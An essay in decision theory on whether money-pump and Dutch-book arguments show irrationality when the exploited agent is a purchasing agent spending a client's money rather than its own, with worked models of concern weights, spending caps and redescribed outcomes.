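# Money-pump and Dutch-book arguments when the exploited agent acts for a principal

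## How money pumps and Dutch books work

A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent, following its own preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. The counterpart for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair according to the agent's degrees of belief but together lose money whatever happens. Philosophers use both to argue that rational preferences and beliefs must have a certain structure. In the textbook cases, the agent loses its own money.

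In this example, the exploited agent loses someone else's money. A purchasing agent, either a person or software, buys packaging for a client and pays from the client's account. Three suppliers compete for the contract.

| Supplier | Price | Delivery | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

The agent prefers whichever of two suppliers does better on at least two of price, quality and delivery. So it prefers A to B (on price and delivery), B to C (on price and quality), and C to A (on delivery and quality). The client starts with supplier A. A broker offers to move the contract to C for a fee of $100, and the agent accepts. The broker then offers to move it from C to B for another $100, and from B back to A for $100 more. The agent accepts both offers. The client now has the contract it started with and $300 less,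 and the broker can make the same offers again.

When people lose their own money this way, the usual response is that something is wrong with their preferences, and often also that they will learn better. It is unclear whether either response applies to an agent that loses a client's money and none of its own. Finding out requires knowing what the arguments assume in their original form, where the person who chooses also pays.

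### Preferences, beliefs and the axioms

An agent that prefers X to Y ranks X above Y when comparing the two. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) treats a preference as a disposition, so an agent can have preferences between options it has never thought about. A degree of belief is a level of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a degree of belief of 0.7 in that claim.

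Expected utility theory joins the two. Call a probability distribution over outcomes a prospect, and let u be a function that gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of a prospect X is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the probability of o times its utility:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

If on-time delivery has utility 10 and late delivery has utility 0, a supplier that delivers on time in 80% of cases has an expected utility of 8. An agent conforms to the theory if some function u exists such that the agent ranks all prospects by their expected utility. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, four axioms suffice to guarantee this:

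- Completeness: for any X and Y, the agent prefers one to the other or is exactly indifferent between them. Robert Aumann, in a passage from 1962 quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), called this "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
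- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after someone mixes the same chance of a third prospect into both. A person who takes a sure $1 million over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, yet takes a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million, violates it.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who would accept no risk of sudden death, however small, for a second candy bar violates it.

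Preferences that satisfy these axioms are coherent, as are degrees of belief that satisfy the axioms of probability. Gustafsson offers a money pump against violations of each of the first three axioms. For continuity, he finds only what he calls almost a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum to change its prospects by an arbitrarily small probability.

### The three-trade pump

Suppose that a shopkeeper ranks the three suppliers in the same cycle as the purchasing agent, but buys for her own shop with her own money. One fee is enough to pump her. If she really prefers A to B, there should be some fee she would pay to have A instead of B. Suppose she would pay more than $100, and let A⁻ stand for "supplier A, and $100 poorer". Gustafsson calls such an option a souring of A, meaning that it is worse in one respect she cares about and otherwise the same. She then prefers A to A⁻, and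 A⁻ to B. Since she prefers C to A, she presumably also prefers C to A⁻.

She starts with A. The broker offers to trade her C for A, then B for C, both at no charge, and she accepts each time. The broker then offers her A for B at a price of $100. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she pays. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original version of this story in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a professor pays a dean $20 three times and ends up with the job offer he started with.

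This version is a weak argument about rationality. The shopkeeper looked at each trade as if it were the only one she would face. If she did so because the broker hid the later offers, her loss may show only that the broker knew more than she did. So we have to assume she knows the full set-up, but then she can avoid the loss.

She escapes by backward induction, which means working out what she would do at the last offer and using that prediction at each earlier one. At the third offer she would take A⁻ over B, so accepting the second offer leads to A⁻, while refusing it leaves her with C. She prefers C to A⁻, so she would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, while refusing it leaves her with A. She prefers C to A, so she accepts the first trade, refuses the second, and ends up with supplier C and all her money, even though her preferences are still cyclic.

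### The Upfront Money Pump

Wlodek Rabinowicz found a first repair in 2000. In his version, the broker repeats an offer whenever the agent refuses it, up to three offers in all, and backward induction leads her to pay. But this reasoning requires her to predict that she would choose rationally even at points she could reach only by a mistake. It is hard to see why she must still trust her own rationality after making one.

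Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the difficulty by putting the fee in the first offer and ending the dealing as soon as the shopkeeper accepts an offer. The shopkeeper holds A and knows the whole sequence in advance.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $100 and keep A | A⁻ | offer 2, where she would take B | accept |
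| 2. Swap A for B | B | offer 3, where she would take C | accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | she keeps A for free | accept |

We can work backward from offer 3, where she would choose between C and A. She prefers C, so she would accept. At offer 2, accepting gives her B, and refusing leads to offer 3 and so to C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept. At offer 1, accepting gives her A⁻, and refusing leads to offer 2 and so to B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she accepts and pays $100 to keep the supplier she already had. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept both the supplier and the $100.

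Because of the order of the offers, the proof needs her to be rational, and to trust that she will be, only at points she can reach by rational choices. Suppose that refusing offer 1 were rational. She would then reach offer 2 still confident in her own rationality. If refusing offer 2 were also rational, she would expect to choose rationally at offer 3, which means taking C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing offer 2 would not be rational, and she would take B. Knowing this at offer 1, she faces a choice between A⁻ and B and prefers A⁻, so refusing offer 1 was not rational either.

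The loss in this example is a hundred dollars, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a version in which it is ruinous. Suppose she still prefers each supplier to the next in the cycle when it costs one cent more. The broker then prepares about a hundred million offers. The last is C for one cent, the one before it is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on back to the opening offer, which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning as before, she accepts the opening offer. Gustafsson does not think his argument needs the large sum, because in his view the sign of irrationality is the exploitation, not the amount lost.

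Gustafsson accepts the objection that her first choice was sensible, because she could not rely on herself to refuse B and C later and paying $100 was the best she could do. His target is the set of preferences that put her in this position. She might also try to escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and then sticking to that resolution. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies at length that at offer 3 she would have to turn down C for A while preferring C, all things considered, and he considers it irrational to choose against one's own preference. If she instead changes her preferences to fit the plan, she has given up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do.

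That reply rests on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on what can still happen from there. Someone who thinks a past plan can be a reason to act will reject this principle. But rejecting it is an unattractive way to defend cyclic preferences, because the agent has to act against a clear preference each time the plan constrains her choice.

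Avoiding exploitation is much easier for an agent with incomplete preferences, so the money-pump argument for completeness is disputed. Elliott Thornley objects, as summarised in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), that such an agent can avoid exploitation if it never accepts an offer it likes less than something it turned down earlier. The dispute also affects Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, which all assume completeness. His argument against cyclic preferences does not assume it, so they are the safer example to reason with.

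### A Dutch book

The same shopkeeper is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it will not. A bookmaker sells her a bet that pays $100 if it rains. At 60% confidence, the fair price is $60, because a 0.6 chance of gaining $40 balances a 0.4 chance of losing $60. The bookmaker also sells her a bet that pays $100 if it does not rain, and she regards $60 as fair for that one too, by the same calculation.

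| Weather | Bet on rain | Bet on no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +$40 | −$60 | −$20 |
| No rain | −$60 | +$40 | −$20 |

She has paid $120 for a guaranteed $100 because her two 60% figures violate the axioms of probability. The axioms require that every degree of belief lie between 0 and 1, that a claim that is certain to be true get 1, and that the probability that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true equal the sum of their probabilities. "Rain or no rain" is certain, so her two figures should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. If she had been 40% confident of each, the bookmaker would have bought the bets from her at $40 each, and she would have collected $80 and paid out $100.

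The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general result that if betting odds break the probability axioms, some set of bets at those odds guarantees one side a loss. R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets at odds that obey the axioms guarantees either side a loss. The converse matters because avoiding a sure loss would be little reason to obey the axioms if people who obeyed them could face one too.

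It is less obvious what the theorem establishes about rationality. The agent can decline to bet, and she may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. A confused or generous one could even take the opposite side of both bets and guarantee her a $20 gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek uses this possibility to build a mock "Czech Book" argument, which concludes that one ought to break the axioms. He also shows how to block it, by letting the agent accept bets that look favourable to her as well as those that look exactly fair. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that the trouble with incoherent beliefs cannot be that they will lose her money. At most, they expose her to a kind of loss that coherent beliefs do not, and some philosophers, including David Christensen, consider the loss only a symptom of a fault in the beliefs.

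### A verdict and a forecast

People draw two conclusions from these cases and sometimes conflate them. The first is that an agent with cyclic preferences or incoherent beliefs is irrational. The second is a prediction that capable agents will become coherent, because incoherence leads to losses and the agents, or whoever builds or employs them, will correct it. Those who expect advanced AI systems to behave like expected-utility maximisers often rely on this prediction.

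The verdict of irrationality needs premises about what rationality requires. Besides Decision-Tree Separability and backward induction, Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to knowingly give up something one cares about for what one could have kept without giving up anything. He also assumes that whether an agent is rational cannot depend on luck, so preferences that would force an irrational choice in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, even when no one is there to exploit the agent. Gustafsson says explicitly that he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, and the verdict does not depend on that likelihood.

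The forecast depends on it almost entirely. The agent has to meet brokers, or situations that work like brokers, often enough for the losses to add up. Somebody with the power to change the agent has to notice and mind. The change also has to remove the cycle, although it would often be easier to stop dealing with that broker or to cap the fees. A shopkeeper with cyclic preferences can solve her practical problem by refusing to pay to switch suppliers more than once a year, without changing those preferences. Some work in economics also counts against the forecast. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites David Laibson and Leeat Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences depart from expected utility theory, and Sven von Widekind (2008) on how such preferences can be evolutionarily stable.

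The difference between the verdict and the forecast is easy to overlook in the shopkeeper's case, because the person whose rationality is in question also feels the loss and can do something about it. In the purchasing agent's case, these roles are split between the agent and the client. On Gustafsson's premises, the verdict holds only if the agent itself cares about the client's $300, but the forecast could come true even if the agent is indifferent to the money, as long as the client minds the loss and can have the agent changed.

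## Whether the agent must care about what is lost

Listing Gustafsson's premises one by one shows where his argument needs the agent to care about the money, but none of the premises specifies whose money it is.

### Where the loss enters the argument

Suppose the purchasing agent faces the Upfront Money Pump and would pay the opening $100 from the client's account. To show that the agent's preferences are irrational, *Money-Pump Arguments* needs seven assumptions:

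1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
2. Because it prefers A to B, there is some souring of A that it also prefers to B.
3. It works backward from the last offer, at least at points it can reach by rational choices.
4. What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen from there.
5. It is irrational to end up knowingly with a souring of A when walking away from every offer would have left the agent with A itself.
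6. The series of offers is possible.
7. Preferences that force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the agent will pay. This outcome violates a requirement of rationality under assumption 5, and assumptions 6 and 7 imply that the fault lies in the preferences rather than the payment.

A loss appears only in assumptions 2 and 5, both times as a souring, which by definition is worse in a respect the agent cares about. Gustafsson also defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If the agent doesn't care about the client's balance, "supplier A" and "supplier A, with the client $100 poorer" are the same outcome, and the fee is not a souring. If the agent gives the balance any weight at all, they are different outcomes and the second is worse. Gustafsson explains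 assumption 5 as a ban on knowingly paying "in some currency you care about" for what one could have kept for free, and adds in a footnote to *Money-Pump Arguments* that there is no special relationship between money and rationality. Neither the definitions nor the assumptions refer to who owns what is lost.

Elliott Thornley, who rejects the money-pump argument for completeness, uses much the same test. He says one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An agent that follows the dominated strategy has lost something it values, and if its loss is someone else's gain, that person has exploited it. Thornley and Gustafsson disagree about how much money pumps prove, but both require the loss to be a loss by the agent's own standards.

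Both definitions also require that the agent get nothing in return, which is easier to overlook when the money belongs to a client. Suppose the broker slips a human purchasing agent $5 for each swap. The client still loses $100 every time, but the agent gains $5, so accepting the swaps is disloyal but no evidence of incoherence. Or suppose the agent is impartial and cares about the broker's money as much as the client's. The agent then has no reason to count the fee as a loss, because the broker gains what the client loses. To pump such an agent, the broker would have to impose a loss that benefits nobody, such as wasted staff hours.

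### Owning money and caring about it

Textbook cases do not separate owning money from caring about it, because most people care about the money they own. But an heir may want to be rid of the money she inherited, and on Gustafsson's account it would not be irrational for her to let a broker have it for nothing.

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to expected utility, gives the opposite case, in which the agent cares about what is lost but does not own it. A hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million of the hospital's money to spend, and he cares only about how many lives he saves, not about money. His options include a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million and a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more lives by doing the reverse, with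 $900,000 left over. More generally, if no single price per life fits his choices, he could have saved more people with the same money, though this is only roughly true when some options are very large compared with the budget. Neither the money nor the lives are his, but he still loses something he cares about when his choices are inconsistent.

Robert cares about the hospital's dollars only because of what they can buy. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) relies on the same kind of concern. It describes a creature that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, quinces to apples, and any fruit to nothing. The creature pays because its preferences are cyclic, and the payment is a loss because it prefers any fruit to nothing and could have spent the money on fruit. A purchasing agent can be in this position if the money left in the client's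 account goes toward things the agent wants the client to have. The money has no such value to the agent if it goes instead to a part of the client's business the agent doesn't care about.

An outsider may find it hard to tell whether the agent has lost anything by its own standards. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an airline claims to have money-pumped a traveller who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The traveller is unworried, since there is nothing odd about wanting to spend a while in Paris. The client's bank statement leaves the same doubt. It shows $300 in fees and the contract back with supplier A, but the agent may have paid the fees to learn how C and B handled an order. Gustafsson restricts this defence by treating outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. It can easily be rational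 to care about trying out two suppliers, but probably not about moving the contract three times just for the sake of moving it.

### Weaker concern, larger losses

A small model suggests that a money pump is not correspondingly weaker against an agent that cares only a little about the client's money. The model is only an illustration and does not come from the literature.

Let δ be the margin by which the agent prefers the supplier on offer to the one it has. Let λ, the concern weight, be how much the agent's own valuation falls for each dollar the client loses. The agent accepts a swap at a fee of f dollars if

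δ > λ × f

so it accepts any fee below δ/λ. Suppose the margin is 2 at each of the three swaps in the cycle.

| λ per dollar | Limit on the fee per swap | Limit on the client's loss per cycle | Limit on the loss as the agent values it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $20 | $60 | 6 |
| 0.01 | $200 | $600 | 6 |
| 0.001 | $2,000 | $6,000 | 6 |

The broker can set a fee as close to these limits as the currency allows, but at exactly $20 or $200 the agent would be indifferent. When λ falls by a factor of ten, the broker can charge ten times as much, so the client loses ten times as much. The agent's own loss stays just under 6, because the broker can raise the fee until it nearly uses up the margin. With these margins, the purchasing agent that paid $100 a swap must have a λ below 0.02. An agent with a λ of 0.1 would have refused to pay $100 but would have paid $19.

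At a λ of zero, there is no limit on the fee and the agent's own loss is zero. If the client has unlimited funds, that loss drops suddenly from 6 to zero when λ reaches zero. With limited funds, it falls gradually. Suppose the account holds $3,000. Once λ is below 0.002, a single cycle can empty the account, and the agent's own loss is then λ times $3,000, which is 3 at a λ of 0.001 and 0.3 at 0.0001.

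The broker can also repeat the cycle. If nobody stops him, the $3,000 lasts about 50 cycles when λ is 0.1 and about 5 when it is 0.01. The agent that cares more loses the money more slowly but still loses all of it, and its loss is larger by its own valuation, at 300 against 30.

An agent that looks ahead would escape the three-fee cycle but not the Upfront Money Pump. It pays only once in that pump, so the limit on the client's loss is $20 if λ is 0.1 or $200 if λ is 0.01, and the agent's own loss stays just under 2. In the ruinous version, each offer costs a fixed amount more than the next, and the agent goes along as long as that amount is below δ/λ. To take $1 million from the client this way, the broker needs a little over 50,000 offers if λ is 0.1 and a little over 5,000 if λ is 0.01.

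*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* points out that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same number changes none of its choices. Multiplying both δ and λ by the same number also changes none of them, so a loss of 6 for one agent is not comparable with a loss of 6 for another. The table therefore compares versions of a single agent that have the same margins but different values of λ. The dollar limits can be compared across agents because they depend only on the ratio of δ to λ.

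If λ is very large, the agent may refuse even the smallest fee the broker can charge. With a margin of 2 and a λ of 300 per dollar, it accepts only fees below two-thirds of a cent, which is less than any coin. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore replaces the certain fee with a lottery. If the agent has a one-in-two chance of paying one cent, the expected cost by its own valuation is 1.5, which is less than 2, so it accepts. The broker collects only half the time but still risks nothing. A forum post called *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* objects that nobody can physically produce arbitrarily small chances, so an agent with small enough margins is safe. The post concedes that this probably implies nothing, since such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between the options.

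### Preferring suppliers for the client's sake

The table holds the margins at 2 while λ changes. That is reasonable if the agent has tastes of its own, like a buyer who enjoys dealing with certain sales staff. It is less reasonable if price, delivery and quality matter to the agent only because they matter to the client. Each margin is then λ times some number of dollars d, the amount by which the agent thinks the swap benefits the client. The agent accepts the fee if

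λ × d > λ × f

and λ cancels, so it accepts any fee below d, however much or little it cares. If d is $20, the margin is 2 at a λ of 0.1 and 0.2 at a λ of 0.01, and the client loses up to $60 per cycle either way. The agent's own loss falls from just under 6 to just under 0.6.

Robert, too, values the transplant, the dialysis machine and the money only for the lives they save. If he cared half as much about every life, he would still buy the same things.

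Many agents will have reasons to swap both for their own sake and for the client's. Suppose each swap is worth 1 to the agent on its own account and, in its opinion, $10 to the client. The highest fee the agent will accept is then 1/λ + 10 dollars. If its concern for the client, λ, falls from 0.1 to 0.01, that limit rises from $20 to $110, and the client's possible loss per cycle rises from $60 to $330. Weaker concern increases the possible loss only to the extent that the agent has its own stake in which supplier wins.

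### A Dutch book at any level of concern

In a Dutch book the agent stakes the client's dollars to win more of the client's dollars, so λ applies equally to both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which someone is 51% confident in a claim and 51% confident in its negation. Let the claim be that dock workers will strike next month. A bookmaker offers the purchasing agent two contracts, one that pays the client $1,000 if there is a strike and one that pays the client $1,000 if there is not. An agent with degree of belief p in an event values a contract on it, at a price of q dollars, at

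p × λ × 1,000 − λ × q = λ × (1,000p − q)

For every λ above zero, this is positive exactly when q is less than 1,000p. If the agent is 51% confident that a contract will pay out, it will buy it at any price under $510. The bookmaker charges $509 for each of the two contracts. The agent buys both because it expects each to gain the client $1, and so spends $1,018 of the client's money for a guaranteed payout of $1,000.

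An agent that cares about the client's money as much as its own would buy the same two contracts as an agent that hardly cares. The bookmaker can also choose the stakes. If each contract pays $100,000 and the prices rise in proportion, the client loses $1,800, and how much the agent cares (λ) still doesn't affect whether it accepts. A client who worries about money pumps has some reason to want a more devoted agent, at least if the agent has its own stake in the options. But to avoid a Dutch book, the client would need an agent with better degrees of belief, because devotion gives no protection against one.

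| | Client's loss, λ = 0.1 | Client's loss, λ = 0.01 | Agent's own loss, λ = 0.1 | Agent's own loss, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money pump, agent has its own reasons | up to $60 | up to $600 | up to 6 | up to 6 |
| Money pump, for the client's sake | up to $60 | up to $60 | up to 6 | up to 0.6 |
| Dutch book, $1,000 contracts at $509 | $18 | $18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The blog post *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) adds two premises to the theorem about sure losses. Ramsey's Thesis ties degrees of belief to the prices at which an agent should be willing to bet, and the Domination Thesis says that degrees of belief that lead to dominated choices are irrational. The post assumes that the agent is risk-neutral and that its utility is linear in some quantity. It uses money for convenience but notes that "any quantity would do", so the client's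 dollars qualify as long as the agent gives each one the same positive value.

The post also says that neither assumption is realistic, and an agent may well care more about the client's last remaining thousand dollars than about the tenth thousand. Such an agent will refuse some large bets that a risk-neutral agent would take, so the bookmaker may have to keep the stakes small. But λ still cancels if it multiplies the agent's whole valuation of the client's holdings, because it then scales the possible gains and losses by the same factor.

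λ no longer cancels if the agent has something else at stake. Suppose that arranging each contract takes effort, which the agent counts as a loss of 0.05. An agent with a λ of 0.1 values the client's expected gain of one dollar at 0.1, so it makes the effort. An agent with a λ of 0.01 values the same gain at only 0.01, so it doesn't arrange the contracts, and the client avoids losing $18. The bookmaker would have to raise the stakes for this agent to arrange them.

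### Why any positive concern is enough

Gustafsson's premises require a souring to be worse in some respect the agent cares about, but it can be worse by any amount. So the argument applies to an agent with cyclic preferences and a λ of one in a million just as it does to the shopkeeper who spends her own money. The Dutch book argument likewise applies at every positive λ.

A loss can show that an agent is irrational even if the agent would barely notice it, though this may seem odd. When the agent has its own reasons for preferring one supplier to another, the loss need not be small, because a broker can raise the fee until it nearly equals the margin by which the agent prefers that supplier. The loss seems less significant when the agent acts only for the client's sake and loses 0.6 where it might have lost 6. But the agent's margins have shrunk by the same factor, so the loss is just as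 large relative to the gains it expected. If the agent cares only about the client's interests, dividing all its values by ten does not change the agent.

For an agent that also cares about other things, the size of the loss matters more to the forecast that the agent will become coherent. According to AI Impacts, one condition for such a change is that the realistic chance of loss is large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. A loss of 0.6 can meet Gustafsson's premises without meeting that condition.

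The dollar figures rest on assumptions that the verdict does not depend on. One is that each margin is a number on the same scale as the fee. For an agent with coherent preferences, the margins are differences between the values it gives the suppliers. If those values are a, b and c, the margins around the cycle are c − a, b − c and a − b. They add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and a broker cannot charge for every step. An agent with cyclic preferences has no consistent values to subtract, so the model has to assign a margin to each pair of suppliers separately. Another assumption is that every dollar counts the same. If λ rises as the client gets poorer, the broker has to lower his fees as the trades continue.

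The purchasing agent's actual rule, to prefer whichever supplier does better on at least two of price, quality and delivery, does not fit the model well. If the agent counts the broker's fee as part of the price, it would pay any fee to move from A to C, because C wins on quality and delivery and has already lost on price. It would pay no more than the difference in price to move from C to B, because with a larger fee B would no longer win on price. No single λ describes this agent, and the $20 and $200 limits do not apply to it. Gustafsson's argument still applies if the agent would rather the client paid less when quality and delivery are equal.

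## An agent that does not care about the principal's money

The purchasing agent compares suppliers partly on price, so it has some interest in what the client pays. It would have no such interest if the amount of plastic in the packaging replaced price as a criterion and the rankings stayed the same.

| Supplier | Plastic | Delivery | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | least | 5 days | worst |
| B | middle | 7 days | best |
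| C | most | 3 days | middle |

The new agent also prefers whichever of two suppliers does better on at least two counts, so it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. But its concern weight, λ, is zero, so it doesn't care how much of the client's money it spends.

### A loss that means nothing to the agent

The broker again moves the contract from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A, charging $100 for each switch. The client ends up $300 poorer, but the agent has supplier A again, as it did at the start, and nothing it cares about has got worse. The fees are therefore not sourings for the agent, and this pump cannot show that the agent is irrational.

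This agent will accept any fee, and its foresight doesn't protect the client. In the Upfront Money Pump, the broker first offers to let the agent keep A for a fee, and the agent expects to end up with B if it refuses. The agent prefers A to B and doesn't count the payment, so in that one offer the broker can take up to the client's whole balance plus any credit the bank allows.

Dutch books work differently, because the client's money is both the stake and the prize. When λ is zero, every bet in the client's dollars is worth nothing to the agent, whatever the price or odds, so it has no reason either to buy or to refuse the two contracts on a dock strike. It may still be 51% confident that there will be a strike and 51% confident that there won't, but its bets with the client's money are no evidence of that. To show the inconsistency, a bookmaker would have to offer stakes the agent cares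 about.

### Charging the agent in something else

A defender of the money-pump argument can make the same move against the agent's preferences. They are still cyclic, and the broker can demand something other than money. This agent cares about delivery times, so suppose it would rather get the same supplier's boxes sooner, and suppose the broker also runs the delivery trucks. He repeats the Upfront Money Pump, but imposes a delay instead of charging money. He first offers to let the agent keep supplier A, with delivery in six days instead of five. The agent accepts because A still beats B on plastic and delivery. If it had refused every offer, it would have kept A with delivery in five days, so it has lost a day by its own standards. The broker could have added a delay of almost two days, since B takes seven days to deliver and A would still have been faster.

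The broker could also have charged the client $10,000 in the same offer. The client might care much more about the money than about the day, but only the day matters in judging the agent.

On Gustafsson's premises, one such pump is enough to show that the agent's preferences are irrational, even when the broker takes only the client's money. The loss of that money does not itself show the irrationality.

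Delivery time is only one of the things the broker can demand. If the agent cares about completing the order, the broker can ask it to accept a one-in-a-hundred chance that the order falls through. He can ask a software agent for an hour of computing time that it would have used for another task, or a human buyer for an hour of her evening. If the agent cares about approval, he can ask it to accept a worse rating. But if its raters mark it down for every dollar it spends, the agent does mind spending, so its λ is not zero.

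### Agents with nothing to pay

This reply relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference, which says that if an agent prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X that it also prefers to Y. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz suppose that their agent satisfies this principle, but *Money-Pump Arguments* treats it as a requirement of rationality. The idea is that an agent that prefers X to Y must do so by some margin, so it should be willing to give up something, perhaps very little, to get X. Without this requirement, an agent could keep its cyclic preferences and avoid exploitation by preferring never to pay for anything. The principle is different from the continuity axiom, which is about gambles.

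An agent may violate the principle because it cares about too little. Suppose it cares only about which of the three names is on the contract. Then there are only three final outcomes, and none is a slightly worse version of another. When the smallest fee is too large, Gustafsson replaces the certain fee with a lottery, but that doesn't help here, because there is no worse version of A for the agent to risk. The broker could demand a small chance that the contract goes to B, but B is not a worse version of A, so Gustafsson's ban on paying for what one could have kept does not cover it. A defender could still call the agent irrational for violating the principle, but it seems odd to call an agent irrational for caring about only one thing, and that criticism has little to do with the cycle.

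Strict priorities can have the same effect. Take an agent that ranks the suppliers in the usual cycle and also wants to save computing time. If the supplier always comes first, the agent will give up any amount of computing time for a supplier it prefers, and the broker can demand as much as he likes. If computing time always comes first, the agent won't give up or even risk a second of it for any supplier, so it swaps only when the swap takes no computing time. It can then go round the cycle forever without losing anything it cares about, while the client pays $100 for each swap.

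Gustafsson argues against strict priorities as part of his case for the continuity axiom. But as *Money-Pump Arguments* makes clear, that argument relies on transitivity and Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. A defender cannot use it against an agent with cyclic preferences and nothing to pay with, because it assumes both points in dispute.

Suppose the client asked only for boxes by Friday, and they will arrive on Wednesday. A day's delay doesn't matter to the agent, so the broker can't use it as a fee. But the agent does care about a 1% chance that the boxes arrive on Saturday, and it may accept that risk to get a supplier it prefers. The case is easier once the boxes have arrived, because the broker has nothing left to threaten. An agent that cared only about the boxes then has no preference between suppliers, and therefore no preference cycle, so one that still prefers some suppliers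 to others must care about something else too.

So the agents that escape Gustafsson's argument have either very few concerns or very rigid ones. Most buyers, human or software, probably have something to lose besides the client's money, so the argument still applies to their cyclic preferences.

### A spending cap

An agent may also be indifferent to the client's money only up to a certain amount. Suppose its only instruction about money is to spend less than $500, and it cares about following that instruction but not about the money itself. If it considers each offer on its own, the broker can charge $100 a swap and move the contract from A to C, to B, to A and back to C, collecting $400. The agent refuses a fifth swap because the fee would bring the total to $500, so the client ends up with C. If the broker had charged $99.80 a swap, he would have collected five fees, or $499 in total.

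The agent has lost nothing by its own standards, because it was under the cap before the first swap and is still under it after the last. Its preferences haven't changed either, so if the client sets a new $500 cap for the next month, the broker can repeat the swaps.

The cap also holds only if the agent minds breaking it enough. Suppose the agent prefers each supplier in the cycle to the one before by a margin of 2. It will refuse the swap that would break the cap if it counts going over as a loss of 3, but accept it if it counts going over as a loss of only 1. Once the cap is broken, further fees don't matter to the agent, so the broker can take the rest of the account. To prevent this, the client could make the agent mind each further dollar of overspending, or have the bank decline charges over the cap.

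It also matters whether the agent needs the budget for anything else. Suppose it has to buy $200 of tape under the same cap, and cares about getting the tape. It can spend up to $299.99 on fees without losing anything it cares about, but any more would leave too little for the tape. A fee in the client's dollars is then a souring after all.

### Overpaying without a cycle

An agent doesn't need cyclic preferences to lose the client's money. Suppose an agent with coherent preferences values supplier A at 6, B at 4 and C at 2, and the client starts with C. The broker can charge for the move to B and again for the move to A, after which he has no better supplier to offer. If λ, the value the agent places on each of the client's dollars, is 0.01, the agent will pay just under $200 for each move. If λ is zero, it will pay any price for the first move, so the broker can take all the money it controls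 in one trade.

The table compares this agent with one that has cyclic preferences and a margin of 2 at each step. It assumes that the agents take each offer as it comes and that nobody stops the broker.

| | Coherent preferences | Cyclic preferences |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.01 | client loses up to $400 | client loses the whole account, in fees of up to $200 |
| λ = 0 | client loses the whole account, possibly in one fee | client loses the whole account, possibly in one fee |

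Coherence limits how often the broker can charge for a better supplier. This protects the client when the agent cares enough to limit the size of each fee, but not when λ is zero.

The client is a little safer starting with A, because the coherent agent then would not pay to switch suppliers. But the agent is still indifferent between keeping the client's money and giving it away, so even a tiny inducement is enough. If the broker offers to fill in a tedious form for $50,000 of the client's money, the agent saves some work and gives up nothing it cares about. It can make this trade without violating any axiom of expected utility theory.

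### Who is exploited

The previous section defined exploiting an agent as gaining what the agent loses by its own standards. The client also has standards, so the broker can exploit the client through the agent without exploiting the agent. Suppose the coherent agent pays $5,000 to move the contract from B to A, when the move is worth only $50 to the client. The broker has gained at the client's expense, but the agent got the supplier it wanted in return for money it doesn't care about.

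A broker can also exploit a buyer without exploiting her client. Suppose a human buyer has cyclic preferences over the suppliers but has no access to the client's account. She pays the broker $20 of her own money for each swap. After three swaps, she has lost $60 and gained nothing, while the client still has supplier A and all its money.

The principal's empty account is therefore poor evidence that the agent is incoherent. To test for incoherence, an auditor would have to find out how the agent ranks each pair of suppliers and whether it gave up anything it cares about.

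### Redescribing the outcomes

If a loss counts only when the agent cares about it, someone could defend any agent by adding to the list of things it cares about. Suppose the developer says that the purchasing agent values obedience and doesn't rank suppliers at all, and that each offer it accepts is worth 1 to it. The broker's three swaps are then worth 3, and "supplier A, after accepting three offers" is a better outcome than "supplier A, after accepting none". On this description, the agent has no cyclic preferences and has lost nothing.

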